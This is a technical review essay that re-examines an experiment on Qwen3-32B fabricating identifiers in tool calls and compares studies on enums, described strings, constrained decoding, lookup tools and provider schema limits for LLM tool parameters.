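The number of calls is also unclear. Both papers refer to 72 tool invocations, one per question, but the May paper gives an average of 11 calls per question in testing, or 4 with a cap of three rounds. At 4 calls per question, each arm would have about 288 calls. If Chethan recorded only the final call for each question, a rejected first attempt would not appear in the table. The statement that there were no retries suggests that no such attempts were left out, although it may mean only that nobody reran a failed question.

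This matters little to a developer who wants to protect a database, because the fabricated value never reaches it, but it matters more to someone who wants to know whether the model has understood the list.

The guarantee also covers only parameters that have a list. One of the aerospace questions is about work order WO-001. The simulation creates work orders as it runs, and Chethan's formal definition of the valid identifiers includes stations, part numbers, failure codes and equipment, but not work orders. The model probably avoided fabricating an identifier here because the number was in the question.

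*PEN-STACK* (2026), which describes a tool layer for agents that design genomes, is a useful model of how to report such a result. It describes its zero as true "by construction", since the agent copies its numbers from tool results. It also presents the comparison rate as an upper bound, because every test request needed a number that only a tool could supply. Chethan likewise calls the zero in the factory experiment an architectural guarantee. The upper-bound caveat also applies, at least in part, to the 43%, since most of the questions required a code that the model had never seen.

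### The 27 empty results

The free-string row of the results table adds up to 72, as if each call belonged to exactly one group. The 27 empty results are supposed to be valid queries that matched no data. Chethan states in the companion paper that such cases are not hallucinations, but later in the same paper attributes all 27 to fabricated identifiers. In the May paper, the 27 are part of the 31.

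| Reading | Calls with a fabricated value | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The 27 were valid queries | 31 of 72 (43%) | Both papers attribute them to fabrication |
| The 27 were further fabrications | 58 of 72 (81%) | Both papers count only 31 |
| The 27 are among the 31 | At least 31 of 72 | 31 and 14 make 45, so 27 other calls have no explanation |

The enum arm is evidence against the first reading, because it used the same questions and data and got no empty results. If 27 of the free-string calls had also used the right identifiers, they should have found the same rows, unless the model got some other argument wrong, such as the time range.

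The results for the production tools support the same conclusion. In the aerospace set, all three questions for these tools require a station code but describe the station only in words. Across six industries that makes 18 calls, and Chethan counts 8 of them as fabrications. The model had no list of codes, and by Chethan's account it reused a valid code from earlier in the conversation only three times in the whole experiment, so at least seven production calls remain unexplained. If the model had left out the station, the tool would presumably have returned data for every station. It seems more likely that the model wrote codes that did not exist and that Chethan recorded those calls as empty results.

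But 81% is probably too high. Five of the twelve aerospace questions need no hidden code, because they either ask for a general summary or contain the identifier, as with WO-001. Across six industries, that makes 30 questions that didn't require the model to guess a code and 42 that did. Since 58 calls failed, at least 16 failures were on questions that gave the model no reason to invent an identifier, and it is unlikely to have invented one in all 16.

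The true rate therefore probably lies between the two figures. Chethan offers the full set of questions, arguments and results on request, and recounting those records could establish the rate.

Chethan also explains the 14 correct calls differently in the two papers. In the May paper, Chethan says the model happened to guess valid identifiers. In the companion paper, Chethan attributes 11 of the calls to tools that take no identifier, and the other three to codes such as S1 that the model reused from an earlier industry. The model could reuse them because all six industries ran in one session and Chethan did not clear the conversation between them.

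The second history is easier to believe. Two of the twelve tools list no identifier among their main parameters, which gives 12 such calls, so 11 successes is about what we would expect. If this history is true, the model never found a valid identifier without help. Excluding those 12 calls, the 31 fabrications are 52% of the remaining 60. The May paper describes the 43% as a share of identifiers, but it is a share of all calls, including some that had no identifier.

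### The p-value

Chethan applies Fisher's exact test, which asks how often chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 31 against 0. If 31 fabrications fell at random among 144 calls, the probability that all of them would land in one particular arm is the number of ways to choose 31 calls from that arm's 72, divided by the number of ways to choose 31 from all 144. Doubling this covers the opposite result as well:

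```
p = 2 × C(72, 31) / C(144, 31) ≈ 1.5 × 10^-11
```

Chethan reports 1.07 × 10^-12, which is about 14 times too small. The companion paper's abstract gives the value as below 10^-12, but both the reported and correct values are above that.

The mistake makes no substantive difference. Both numbers are tiny, and the test was redundant because enforcement already rules out fabricated values in one arm. Chethan acknowledges this redundancy and includes the test for completeness.

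The test also treats the 144 calls as independent, but both arms used the same 72 questions, which are variations on twelve patterns, and the model could read its earlier exchanges. The 95% confidence interval of 32% to 55% around the free-string rate is probably too narrow for the same reason. If all 58 failed calls were fabrications, the interval by the same method would be 70% to 88%. The two intervals do not overlap, so the uncertainty about how to classify the calls is greater than the sampling error.

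### Chethan's limits and replies

Chethan considers the use of a single model the most serious limitation and warns readers not to generalise the 43%. Each question also had only one wording, so the experiment did not test whether "the machining center" produces a different error from "CNC station". Repeating the questions would not test this either, because the same input should give the same output at temperature 0. One person designed the factories, wrote the questions and judged the answers.

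The configuration files also made the list of valid codes easy to obtain. In an old plant with inherited names and undocumented equipment, someone would first have to find out which codes are valid, and Chethan expects this to be the harder project in many cases. The experiment's largest site had only 14 stations, so it did not test Chethan's claim that models choose just as accurately from 50 stations as from six. Chethan also did not test which of the configuration file's 45 entries the tools need, so a plain list of station codes and names might have worked equally well.

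Chethan also answers three objections. The first is that models already reason well enough without a list, and Chethan cites the 43% in response. This is a good reply to anyone who would give the model no list, but it doesn't address a developer who would put the list in the prompt. The second is that such configurations take too much work to maintain. Chethan estimates 4 to 8 hours of writing per industry and one to three days of research, and argues that the alternative is agents that diverge without anyone noticing. The third is that models absorb the structure of a domain in training. Chethan replies that nobody can inspect that knowledge or share it between agents, and that regulators require explicit rules. This last reply seems right, and would hold even if the fabrication rate were much lower.

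### Does the 43% apply to other models?

Chethan planned to repeat the 72 questions with three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Neither that follow-up nor an independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The available invention rates for other models come from experiments that define invention differently.

*System 1 agents* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2026) provides the most relevant recent figures. The study tested nine open-weight models on 2,126 requests for 157 imaging and biomedical tools, with reasoning switched on and off. Between 5.5% and 19.7% of the calls contained at least one invented value. For Qwen3.8-27B, a later model of similar size from the same family as Chethan's, the rate was roughly 10% to 13%. Most of the invented values were settings the user had not mentioned, such as file paths and options.

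These rates are lower than 43% partly because the task is easier. The requests contain the values the tools need, in a form the tools accept, so the model seldom has to translate a name into a local code. Tzanis and Klontzas also define invention more leniently, accepting any value that appears in the request, ignoring capitals, spaces and hyphens. If a user asked about the bonding station, "Bonding-Station" would pass, although Chethan counts it as a fabrication.

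A second test by Tzanis and Klontzas is closer to Chethan's situation. In 174 requests, they left out a value that the tool required. Models invented the value in 0% to 62.1% of these requests, depending on the model and the setting. Qwen3.8-27B had the highest rate, 62.1% without reasoning, which fell to 31% with reasoning. The two settings with a rate of 0% used small models that tended not to call tools at all, and made no call for 24.3% and 36.5% of the complete requests.

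Tzanis and Klontzas also built agents that generate no text and fill each parameter by choosing from a list of options. These agents invented nothing in 10,888 calls, which again follows from the design. This time the researchers also checked whether the choices were right, and the agents filled between 89.8% and 97.0% of the stated values correctly.

In that study, reasoning reduced the invention of missing values in eight of the nine models. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite effect on a different kind of error. The researchers gave models requests that required a missing tool, and another model judged whether they invented a tool, misused an irrelevant one or answered as if they had the data. With no tools, Qwen3-32B, the model in Chethan's experiment, made one of these errors in 5.1% of cases with thinking mode off and 8.8% with it on. With one irrelevant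 tool, the rates were 46.6% and 50.7%.

Yin and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to use tools, with two training methods that differed only in whether the model had to reason before acting. Its error rate without tools rose from 34.8% to 41.4% after training with no reasoning step, and to 90.2% after training with one. This is good evidence that some reasoning training makes models more likely to act when they shouldn't.

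These figures don't measure invented parameter values, so the agreement between 46.6% and Chethan's 43% is a coincidence. The comparison does reveal a gap in Chethan's report, which doesn't state whether thinking mode was on. Models also differ widely on a single test. Among those without added reasoning, the error rate with no tools ranged from 1.0% for Kimi-K2, a very large model, to 62.5% for Llama 3.1-8B.

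The software around the model also affects such rates. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested 13 models and found that they fabricated results for tools they had not run at rates from 0% to 42.5%. In most of the cases it examined from proprietary models, the model had written a tool call and a final answer together, and the software accepted the answer before running the call. One model, Qwen2.5-14B, called tools in 61% of runs with that software and in 93.5% with its native calling format. Chethan's 43% is likewise specific to Qwen3-32B on the Fuse platform, with the tool descriptions and uncleared conversation used in that test.

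Stronger models still get many arguments wrong. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Getting the Parameters Right* that Claude Opus 4.7, given no examples, filled in all the parameters correctly in only 33.4% of calls on NESTFUL, a benchmark of nested tool calls. In their audit of seven frontier models, just 2.1% of the failed calls broke the schema. The rest followed the schema but contained wrong values. The audit does not separate nonexistent values from real values that were wrong for the question, so its results cannot be compared directly with the 43%. But it shows that a schema check catches very few of these models' errors when the schema accepts almost any value.

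## Comparisons that give both designs the same list

A described string for the factory tool, with the valid codes in its description, might look like this:

```json
"station_id": {
  "type": "string",
  "description": "S1 = CNC milling, S2 = drilling, S3 = riveting, S4 = bonding, S5 = non-destructive testing, S6 = final assembly"
}
```

The model can now read that the bonding station is S4, but it can still write BOND-1. Chethan's experiment did not test this design. Several other comparisons, most of them from 2026, give both designs the same list or something close to it. A described string did about as well as an enum with capable commercial models, but restricting the output made a large difference with older open models. None of these tests used arbitrary local codes such as S4, so they don't show how the two designs would compare in the factory case.

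### A list in the description

In *Do stricter MCP tool schemas increase agent reliability?*, Pamela Fox (2026) compared the designs in a tool that adds expenses to a database. Each expense has a date, an amount, a short description and one of ten categories, such as "Food & drink" or "Transit and Fuel". Fox wrote 17 requests, such as "Yesterday I bought a sandwich for $12.50", and decided which category was right for each. An agent handled every request with each of four versions of the category parameter. Two versions were plain enums, one declared with Python's Literal and the other with its Enum.

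| Category parameter | Calls made, gpt-4.1-mini | Correct, gpt-4.1-mini | Correct, gpt-4o | Correct, gpt-5.3-codex | Schema tokens, gpt-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Described string | 15 of 17 | 14 | 17 | 15 | 374 |
| Enum (Literal) | 16 of 17 | 13 | 15 | 13 | 412 |
| Enum (Enum) | 16 of 17 | 13 | 14 | 13 | 424 |
| Enum with description | 17 of 17 | 15 | 17 | 15 | 836 |

The other two models made all 17 calls with every version. Across all three models, the described string produced 46 correct categories for 51 requests, the described enum produced 47, and the two bare enums produced 41 and 40.

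Literal and Enum produce the same JSON Schema, yet gpt-4o scored 15 with one and 14 with the other. A difference of one case can therefore be noise, and the described string and the described enum differ by only one case in total. The gap between the described versions and the bare enums is more convincing because it is in the same direction for all three models. But the models all answered the same 17 requests, so one or two awkward requests could account for much of the gap. Fox also repeated the gpt-5.3-codex test with different agent software and got identical scores.

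With the described string, the models gave the wrong category in only three of 49 calls, so at most 6% of calls can have used a category that was not on the list, assuming that Fox required an exact match. Chethan counted fabricated values in 43% of calls without a list. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, since the expense categories are ordinary English phrases, but the low rate suggests that a visible list removes most fabrication even when nothing enforces it.

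Fox did not score a bare string for the category, so the test can't show how much the list itself helped. In 83 calls with a bare string, the models' choices of category varied widely.

Fox did compare a bare string for the date with a string whose description gave the format, a date type and a regular expression. Each model scored the same with all four: 12 of 17 for gpt-4.1-mini, 15 for gpt-4o and 17 for gpt-5.3-codex. The remaining errors were in date arithmetic, such as working out "two Mondays ago". The models could already write dates in the usual format, just as the models in the tests by Li and colleagues could already produce the two-letter language codes.

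The described string gives the model more information than the bare enum, because the description that Fox prints contains advice as well as the list, for example that groceries and coffee count as "Food & drink". Fox attributes the bare enums' extra errors to the lack of this advice, which is plausible because adding a description to the enum raised its score to the described string's.

The described string in the test may not have contained the advice. A string with ten categories and advice should take more tokens than an enum with the ten categories alone, but Fox reports 374 tokens for the string and 412 for the enum. The advice also tells the model not to ask follow-up questions about the category, yet gpt-4.1-mini asked the user for clarification instead of making a call most often with this version. Perhaps Fox tested a shorter description that only lists the categories. If so, the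 advice can't explain why the string did better than the bare enums.

The token counts are a poor guide to how many tokens each schema uses, because they must include other text. They differ by 12 between the two identical enums, and for gpt-5.3-codex they rise from 862 to 1,114 as reasoning effort increases, although the schema stays the same.

Some of the errors are debatable too. Fox put a $200 spa treatment under "Health & Fitness", while gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-5.3-codex chose "Apparel and Beauty". The advice supports either answer, since it assigns wellness to "Health & Fitness" and personal care to "Apparel and Beauty". An enum can't resolve this, because both values are on the list.

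Fox had expected stricter schemas to perform clearly better, but concluded that current models mostly need clear wording, which a description can provide. Fox would still use an enum for the category because it makes the tool's code cleaner and lets the server validate the value. This seems the right conclusion for a short list.

A test in Arcade's *MCP Tool Evaluation Benchmark Report* gives similar results for a string parameter with a description. Arcade supplies tools for agents and promotes its own testing software, so it has an interest in showing that tool definitions matter. It asked each of 14 models, from gpt-3.5-turbo to Claude Opus 4.5, to schedule a product demonstration three times. With a vague tool definition, every model failed every time. The models wrote "2pm" where the tool expected a full date and time, and made up meeting types.

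The improved definition kept the meeting type as a string and listed the options in its description as "demo | review | planning | 1:1". All 42 runs passed, and 41 scored 100%. Even the oldest and smallest models chose a listed value without an enum. However, Arcade tested only one request with a list of four values, improved the parameter names and format descriptions at the same time, and had no enum version for comparison.

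### The same rules in prose and in JSON Schema

In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) took more care to give both designs the same information. For each tool, they wrote one set of rules covering parameter names, types, required fields, permitted values and numeric limits. From these rules they generated a JSON Schema and a prose description that listed the permitted values.

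In both versions, code rejected any call that broke the rules. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of how the rules are presented to the model, and it doesn't test constrained decoding.

The tasks were to diagnose software faults from logs, metrics, configuration files and code. In their March 2026 pilot, Sigdel and Baral gave eight such tasks to one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which could take 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps. They scored 276 runs. The model solved no task in any of them, but its errors changed:

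| Average number per run | Prose | JSON Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid calls | 5.39 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that failed when executed | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Valid calls that were unproductive | 0.93 | 3.03 |
| Total | 6.86 | 6.75 |

The schema reduced invalid calls by 31%, but the total number of bad calls hardly changed. The four step limits average seven, so nearly every available step ended in some kind of failure. A model that makes fewer invalid calls will then almost inevitably make more bad calls of another kind. The rise from 0.93 to 3.03 is therefore weak evidence that schemas make models choose worse actions. More likely, the model could not do the task, and the schema only changed how it failed.

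A third version used the same schema and also told the model which field was wrong and what the rule was. Its averages were identical to the plain schema's on all three measures, which suggests that this model did not use the messages. Validation and retries may therefore be unreliable with a very small model, since a retry only helps if the model can act on the error.

The model has 0.5 billion parameters, about one sixty-fourth as many as the Qwen3-32B that Chethan used, and is much weaker than the models in Fox's test, so the 31% reduction may not carry over to those models. Sigdel and Baral don't report how many of the invalid calls used a value outside an enum, as opposed to leaving out a field or using the wrong type. Still, the pilot shows that a formal schema can help a weak model follow rules it could also have read in prose.

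### Adding constrained decoding

Code generation provides the strongest evidence that restriction can help a model that already has the documentation. In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (July 2026), Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues asked models to write JavaScript calls to services such as Slack and Google Calendar, in 395 constructed tasks and 28 from real code. They converted each service's official specification into constraints that blocked any address, parameter name or data type the specification did not allow.

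In the version closest to a tool call, the model already had the correct address and only had to fill in the arguments. These are the averages for the open models on the constructed tasks, with the third row obtained by subtraction:

| Result | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 26% | 57% |
| Contains something the specification doesn't allow | 39% | 0% |
| Runs and follows the specification, but is wrong | about 33% | about 28% |
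| Does not run | 2% | 15% |

The constraints eliminated the second kind of error and more than doubled the share of correct calls. They barely reduced the third kind, in which the call is legal but doesn't do what the task required. Typical causes are a missing parameter, an unnecessary one or a wrong value.

The constraints limited parameter names to a list but values only to a data type. This effectively made each name an enum and left each text value a free string, so the study contains both designs. In code that ran, models supplied an average of 63% of the expected parameters without constraints and 97% with them. The improvement was much smaller for values, which had no list. Once a model had the right parameter, it also had the right value 90% of the time without constraints and 93% with them.

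The share of code that doesn't run rose from 2% to 15%, which is a real drawback. Maninger and colleagues suggest that masking may have distorted the models' token probabilities. JSON tool calls have a much simpler structure than JavaScript, so the problem should be smaller for them.

The unconstrained models had no documentation and had to remember each service's parameters. The table above therefore mixes the effect of information with the effect of restriction, as Chethan's experiment does. Maninger and colleagues came closer to separating them by adding a search system that put the five most relevant sections of documentation in the prompt. The right section was among the five for about 95% of tasks.

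With this documentation alone, models produced 60% fewer calls that broke the specification, but the share of correct calls stayed at about a quarter. Many models began adding optional parameters simply because the documentation mentioned them. For example, models often added a debugging option that every Asana endpoint accepts and that appeared in all the retrieved Asana sections.

With both documentation and constraints, no call broke the specification, and on average roughly half the calls were correct. So the constraints helped a great deal even though the model could read the rules. But adding documentation to the constraints lowered the average share of correct calls by 14% in relative terms. Developers who add a long list to a description should check that the model doesn't start using values merely because they are listed.

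These were base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, and most date from 2023 or 2024. Such models are likely to be poor at obeying a list in a prompt, which may be why constraints helped them so much and made so little difference in Fox's test. On the 28 real tasks, however, constraints lowered the scores of three of the 23 models when the address was given and of six when it was not. Maninger and colleagues' recommendation to use constraints "unconditionally" goes somewhat further than these results support.

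*Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, September 2026) tested constraints on a model that had already learned to call tools. The test used 2,748 requests for simulated devices and services such as thermostats, car controls and calendars. Two-thirds of the parameters were enums, with 2 to 19 values each. The model could read these values, and code rejected any invalid call and returned an error so that the model could try again. Qwen3-4B completed 77% of the requests with this setup, and the same percentage when constrained decoding also forced its first call to follow the schema.

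This is the most direct measurement of what constrained decoding adds to a visible enum backed by validation, and for this model it added nothing. The test covered only one small model and constrained only the first call, while the average request needed 2.8 calls. It also did not measure the value of validation, which was present in both conditions.

Constrained decoding did help when the schema was unusual. Liu and colleagues merged all the functions for a device into a single tool, with an enum to select the function. Qwen3-4B often ignored the new arrangement and called the functions directly by name, so its success rate fell to 36%. Constraining the first call raised the rate by 29 points, and adding one sentence that explained how to call the tool raised it by 28. On another schema, the model had to ask for a list of functions before using one. There the instruction added 45 points,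 but the constraint added only 2 because the model's mistake was no longer in the form of its first call.

### The text around the list

Fox's bare enums did worse than the described versions, but Liu and colleagues found no such loss when they removed every description and left only names, types and enums. Every model stayed close to its original score, with Qwen3-4B going from 77% to 78%. This is probably because their values, such as "heat", "cool" and "upstairs", need no description, and nearly every request contained enough information to identify the right one. Fox's categories overlap, so they need descriptions to mark the boundaries between them, and the codes S1 to S6 need descriptions even more.

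Where the model read the list also made little difference. In one version, Liu and colleagues moved enum values into the names of tools, so that a thermostat tool with five modes became five tools, such as set_thermostat_mode_heat. Success rates stayed about the same. In another, they replaced an enum parameter with a lookup tool that took free text from the agent and returned a reference to the matching value. Models that managed the extra call did at least as well as with the enum, and Qwen3-4B again scored 77%. The lookup tool is the closest the study comes to a free-string parameter, but code translated the text into a valid value before anything ran.

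More description is not always better. *Automated Creation and Enrichment Framework for Improved Invocation of Enterprise APIs*, by Agarwal, Gupta and colleagues, describes a method that uses a model to write descriptions and examples for a company's tools. IBM developed the method and includes it in one of its products, so this is also a vendor's test. Agarwal and colleagues measured the share of arguments that were wrong or had no basis in the request, counting only requests for which the agent chose the right tool.

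On tools for Kubernetes, a system for managing software on servers, the results varied with the model:

| Wrong or invented arguments | Original text | Tool and parameter descriptions | Descriptions and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-8B | 5.3% | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| Llama-70B | 19.1% | 13.4% | 12.0% |
| Llama-405B | 11.3% | 12.2% | 13.7% |

Llama-70B improved with each addition. Granite-8B improved with the descriptions but did worse than at the start once it also had examples, and the largest model got slightly worse throughout. The test had only 164 requests and no enum version, so it can't show whether restricting the values would have prevented these errors. It does show that the wording of a description can change the error rate by several points, as much as many of the differences between schemas in the other studies. A comparison of a string with an enum therefore needs the same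 wording in both.

Parameter names matter in a similar way. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (October 2026) found that changing a parameter's name or adding an optional parameter can change which of two tools a model selects, while field descriptions had no consistent effect. Fox avoided this problem by showing the agent only one version of the tool at a time. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports that renaming parameters to suit Llama 3.2-3B increased how often it identified the right ones, from 20.0% to 23.8%.

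### What each comparison held constant

None of these studies compares a described string with an enforced enum while keeping the rest of the text identical. Such a test would also need values the model can't guess, and far more than 17 requests to detect a difference of a few points.

| Study | Held constant | Changed | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | Requests, agent and list of categories | Enum or string, and the description | A described string can match a described enum for ten plain-language values |
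| Sigdel and Baral | Rules, tasks and validation | Prose or JSON Schema | A schema reduced invalid calls by a very small model, without solving any tasks |
| Maninger and colleagues, with documentation | Tasks and retrieved documentation | Constrained decoding | Constraints help base models that can read the rules, but leave many legal but wrong calls |
| Liu and colleagues | Requests, available actions and validation | Form of the schema, and in one test constrained decoding | Constraining the first call added nothing to a visible enum for one small model |
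| Arcade (vendor) | The request and the models | Names, formats and descriptions together | A list of four values in a description can be enough, even for older models |
| Agarwal and colleagues (vendor) | Requests and tools | Descriptions and examples | Extra text helps some models and harms others |

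## Choosing which parameters to enumerate

An enum suits a parameter whose permitted values are few, known before the request and slow to change. Most database tools take some parameters that meet these criteria and others that don't. Chethan's twelve factory tools take station codes and severity levels, but also serial numbers and work orders, so the developer has to decide for each parameter.

| Kind of parameter | Examples | Suitable design |
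|---|---|---|
| Closed set | Severity, order status, grouping by day or week | Enum |
| Small, stable table | Stations, warehouses, product lines | Enum generated from the database |
| Large or fast-growing table | Customers, suppliers in a big company | Lookup tool, then a free string that code checks |
| Identifier the user states | "WO-001", a serial number | Free string with a pattern, which code checks |
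| Date or period | Order date, number of days to cover | Date format, or a whole number |

### Closed sets and small tables

The software defines the values of a closed set. A grouping parameter accepts "week" because a developer wrote a query that groups by week, and the list changes only when the code does. An enum for such a parameter takes little effort and is very unlikely to go out of date.

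Li and colleagues measured what happens when a tool omits such a list. The department parameter of one people-search service accepts at least eighteen values, but its description gives only one example, "executive". Twelve models used the parameter 88 times on tasks that needed another department, and every attempt failed. With the accepted values in an enum, none of 89 attempts failed. For two other parameters, whose descriptions already listed their values, the models failed in 9 of 178 attempts without an enum and 1 of 176 with one. So most of the benefit came from showing the models the complete list. A developer who can't use an enum should at least write out every value, since a single example led the models to invent others.

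In an audit of 721,320 parameters from 2,501 public API descriptions, Li and colleagues found that 7.5% declared an enum and 84.8% had no rule that code could check. Many of those parameters are names or search terms that don't need an enum. But 40.1% of the API descriptions stated at least one restriction in prose that the schema left out, so a developer who builds tools from an API description should check the prose for lists of allowed values.

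Stations and warehouses are rows in a table, but the table is short and seldom changes. Chethan's simulated sites have 6 or 14 stations and 24 to 28 failure codes each. Lists this short fit in an enum, provided a program generates them from the database. Each failure code belongs to a particular station, so a flat enum of all 24 aerospace codes would let an agent ask for a bonding defect at the riveting station. Ordinary code can check that the code and station match before the query runs.

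### Identifiers, dates and parameters to leave out

Chethan's aerospace plant creates about eight work orders a day. An enum of them would pass 1,000 values after about four months and would be out of date as soon as the plant created the next order.

An enum can also do harm when the user states the identifier. Suppose a user means order WO-0171 but types WO-0117, which doesn't exist. With a free string, the model copies the number, code finds no such order, and the agent can tell the user so. With an enforced enum, the model can't write that number and has to choose another order, so the user may receive an accurate report about the wrong order.

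Dates have too many values to list, and Fox's tests showed that models already write them in the usual format. The mistakes in those tests came from date arithmetic, which code can do instead. Chethan's tools take a number of days, so the model can write 30 without calculating the start date. A developer could also offer an enum of common periods, such as "last_7_days" and "this_month", alongside explicit start and end dates.

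A short enum can also replace a numeric limit. Anthropic's constrained decoding doesn't support minimum and maximum values, and Anthropic's flight search example lists the allowed numbers of passengers as an enum of the whole numbers from 1 to 10. The same approach would work for a parameter that sets how many defects to return.

Other formats need more care than dates because they are local conventions. The people-search service expects a comma in company size ranges, as in "51,200". When Li and colleagues wrote "51-200" in the search for vice presidents, the server ignored the filter and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size filter, instead of 28,417. This is arguably worse than BOND-1, because a large result gives the agent no reason to suspect an error. A pattern in the schema or an enum of size bands would have stopped the call. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes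 a weaker aid, a list of example inputs that the model sees alongside the schema.

Some parameters should be hidden from the model because it cannot determine their values, such as the marker for the next page of results. Code can supply these values instead. When Li and colleagues exposed all twenty parameters of one service, two models filled in such a value in every call, while five others never did.

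### What a list costs in tokens

The model reads the whole list on every request, whether or not it uses the parameter. At about five tokens per value, including the quotation marks and comma, a list of 6 stations takes 30 tokens, 50 stations take 250, and 5,000 stations take 25,000.

These figures multiply with the number of tools that use the list and the number of requests to the model. Seven of Chethan's twelve tools take a station code, so each of those seven would include its own copy of the list. An agent that makes four tool calls in sequence needs five requests, one for each call and one for the answer.

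| Values in the list | One tool, one request | Seven tools, one request | Seven tools, five requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 210 | 1,050 |
| 50 | 250 | 1,750 | 8,750 |
| 5,000 | 25,000 | 175,000 | 875,000 |

The lists in the first two rows are small enough to include. One copy of the list in the third row would fill more than three quarters of the 32,000-token context that Qwen3-32B had in Chethan's experiment. Prompt caching, in which a provider reuses its processing of an unchanged opening of the prompt, reduces the cost of repeated lists but not the space they take up in the model's context.

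### The providers' limits

OpenAI allows up to 1,000 enum values per schema, across all parameters. If a single enum has more than 250 text values, those values may total at most 15,000 characters. An enum of 1,000 values can therefore average only 15 characters per value, and an enum of standard 36-character random identifiers can hold at most 416. A schema may have up to 5,000 properties, and all its names and enum values may total up to 120,000 characters. The limit on enum values used to be lower, and in the forum thread *500 Enums Limitation in Structured Output*, a developer reports that OpenAI's server rejected a schema with 520 values because the maximum was then 500.

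Anthropic does not publish a maximum number of enum values. It limits the size of the compiled grammar, which depends on how the parts of all the schemas in a request interact, and the API returns an error if the grammar is too complex. A developer therefore has to try a list of 800 suppliers to find out whether it fits.

Google Cloud's *Structured output*, which covers schemas for a model's answers rather than for tool arguments, also gives no maximum number of enum values. It warns that enums with many values can cause an error and advises shortening the values or using fewer of them. In the thread *Error with too many enums in structured output*, a developer using Gemini 2.5 Flash reports that a request worked with 3 values and failed with about 100. That model is now old, and the limit may have changed.

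| | Enum values | Pattern rules | Date format |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,000 per schema | Supported, except in fine-tuned models | Supported, except in fine-tuned models |
| Anthropic | No published number | Simple patterns only | Supported |
| Google Cloud, answer schemas | No published number | Not on the list of supported fields | Supported |

Google Cloud ignores schema fields it doesn't support, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic return an error. A pattern that works with one provider could therefore stop having any effect after a move to Google, without any warning to the developer.

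### Does accuracy fall as the list grows?

Chethan claims that models handle larger enums "without degradation in parameter selection accuracy", but gives no data. The closest measurements point the other way.

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested models by giving them a question and a numbered list of options and asking for the number of the one correct option. Accuracy fell for every model as the lists grew from 5 options to 160, and in one task to 640.

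| Model and task | 5 options | 160 options | 640 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medical diagnosis | 98.5% | 77.5% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, choosing a relevant passage | 99.3% | 91.2% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a relevant passage | 95.3% | 62.2% | not tested |
| Phi-4-mini, choosing a relevant passage | 88.0% | 28.7% | not tested |

The longer prompt explains only a small part of this. When Lin and colleagues kept the list the same and added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text, the change in accuracy ranged from −8.5 to +7 points. The models also favoured options near the top. With 160 medical options, the three open models chose from the first fifth of the list 46% to 81% of the time, although the correct answers were spread evenly.

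Position may matter in shorter lists too. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) tested two models on lists of 2 to 35 options. In two sets of questions, accuracy was 6 to 8 points higher when the correct option came first than when it came last. This evidence is weak because the comparison was added after the original test, and that test found an effect beyond chance in only one of six cases.

None of these tests used tool arguments. The options in the table above averaged 90 to 116 tokens, while a typical enum value has about five. Accuracy also fell in tasks where the options averaged 9 to 14 tokens, so shorter options don't remove the problem. But a diagnosis requires the model to weigh similar candidates, whereas a user who says "the Leeds warehouse" has nearly named the value. I expect a smaller loss in that case, and a larger one for a list of 160 overlapping product categories. Chethan may be right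 about 50 well-named stations and a capable model, but nobody has supplied evidence that the claim holds for several hundred values.

Choosing in stages recovers some of the lost accuracy. Lin and colleagues split the list into groups, had the model pick one option from each, and repeated this with the winners until one was left. With 160 options, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by about 20 points in both the medical and the passage task. In a large factory, the model could similarly choose the area first and then a station within it, which would take an extra call.

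### What to use instead of a long enum

**A lookup tool.** The agent passes the customer's name as the user gave it, and code searches the database:

```json
{
  "name": "find_customer",
  "description": "Search customers by name. Returns up to 10 matches.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "name": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["name"]
  }
}
```

The result might be:

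```json
{
  "matches": [
    { "customer_id": "C-20417", "name": "Meyer Tools", "city": "Bremen" },
    { "customer_id": "C-08833", "name": "Meyer & Sons", "city": "Leeds" }
  ]
}
```

The agent then calls the order tool with one of these identifiers. The cities let it choose between the two Meyers or ask the user which one they mean. The order tool still has to check that the identifier exists, because the agent may skip the search or copy the result incorrectly. Liu and colleagues found that a lookup tool can do as well as an enum.

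This works only if the search is good. On the people-search service, the value for information security is "it", and a search for similar spellings would never match the two. In Chethan's industrial example, one temperature sensor is TT-4201 to the process engineers, %IW64 in the control program and ReflowZone4 in the production system. A lookup tool needs a table of such aliases. It should also return an explicit "no match", so that the agent doesn't mistake a failed search for a customer with no orders.

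**An enum for each request.** The application can run the search itself, before it calls the model, and list only the matches:

```python
matches = search_customers(question, limit=10)
customer_id = {
    "type": ["string", "null"],
    "enum": [m["id"] for m in matches] + [None],
    "description": "; ".join(f"{m['id']} = {m['name']}" for m in matches),
}
```

This saves the agent a call, and ten identifiers take only about 50 tokens, plus their names. It also keeps the protection of strict mode for a table of any size. But if the search misses the right customer, strict mode prevents the model from choosing that customer, which is why the list includes null. The schema also changes with almost every question, so the provider has to compile a new grammar each time. I would use this method where one search at the start can find every customer the agent needs, and a lookup tool where the agent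 may need another customer partway through.

A **pattern** such as `^WO-[0-9]{4}$` requires an order number to have the right form. It stops a model from writing "latest order" or a customer's name, but WO-9999 passes whether or not the order exists. Any pattern loose enough to cover a plant's real codes would probably also accept a convincing imitation such as BOND-VOID-002. A pattern therefore prevents some wasted queries but can't replace the check that a value exists.

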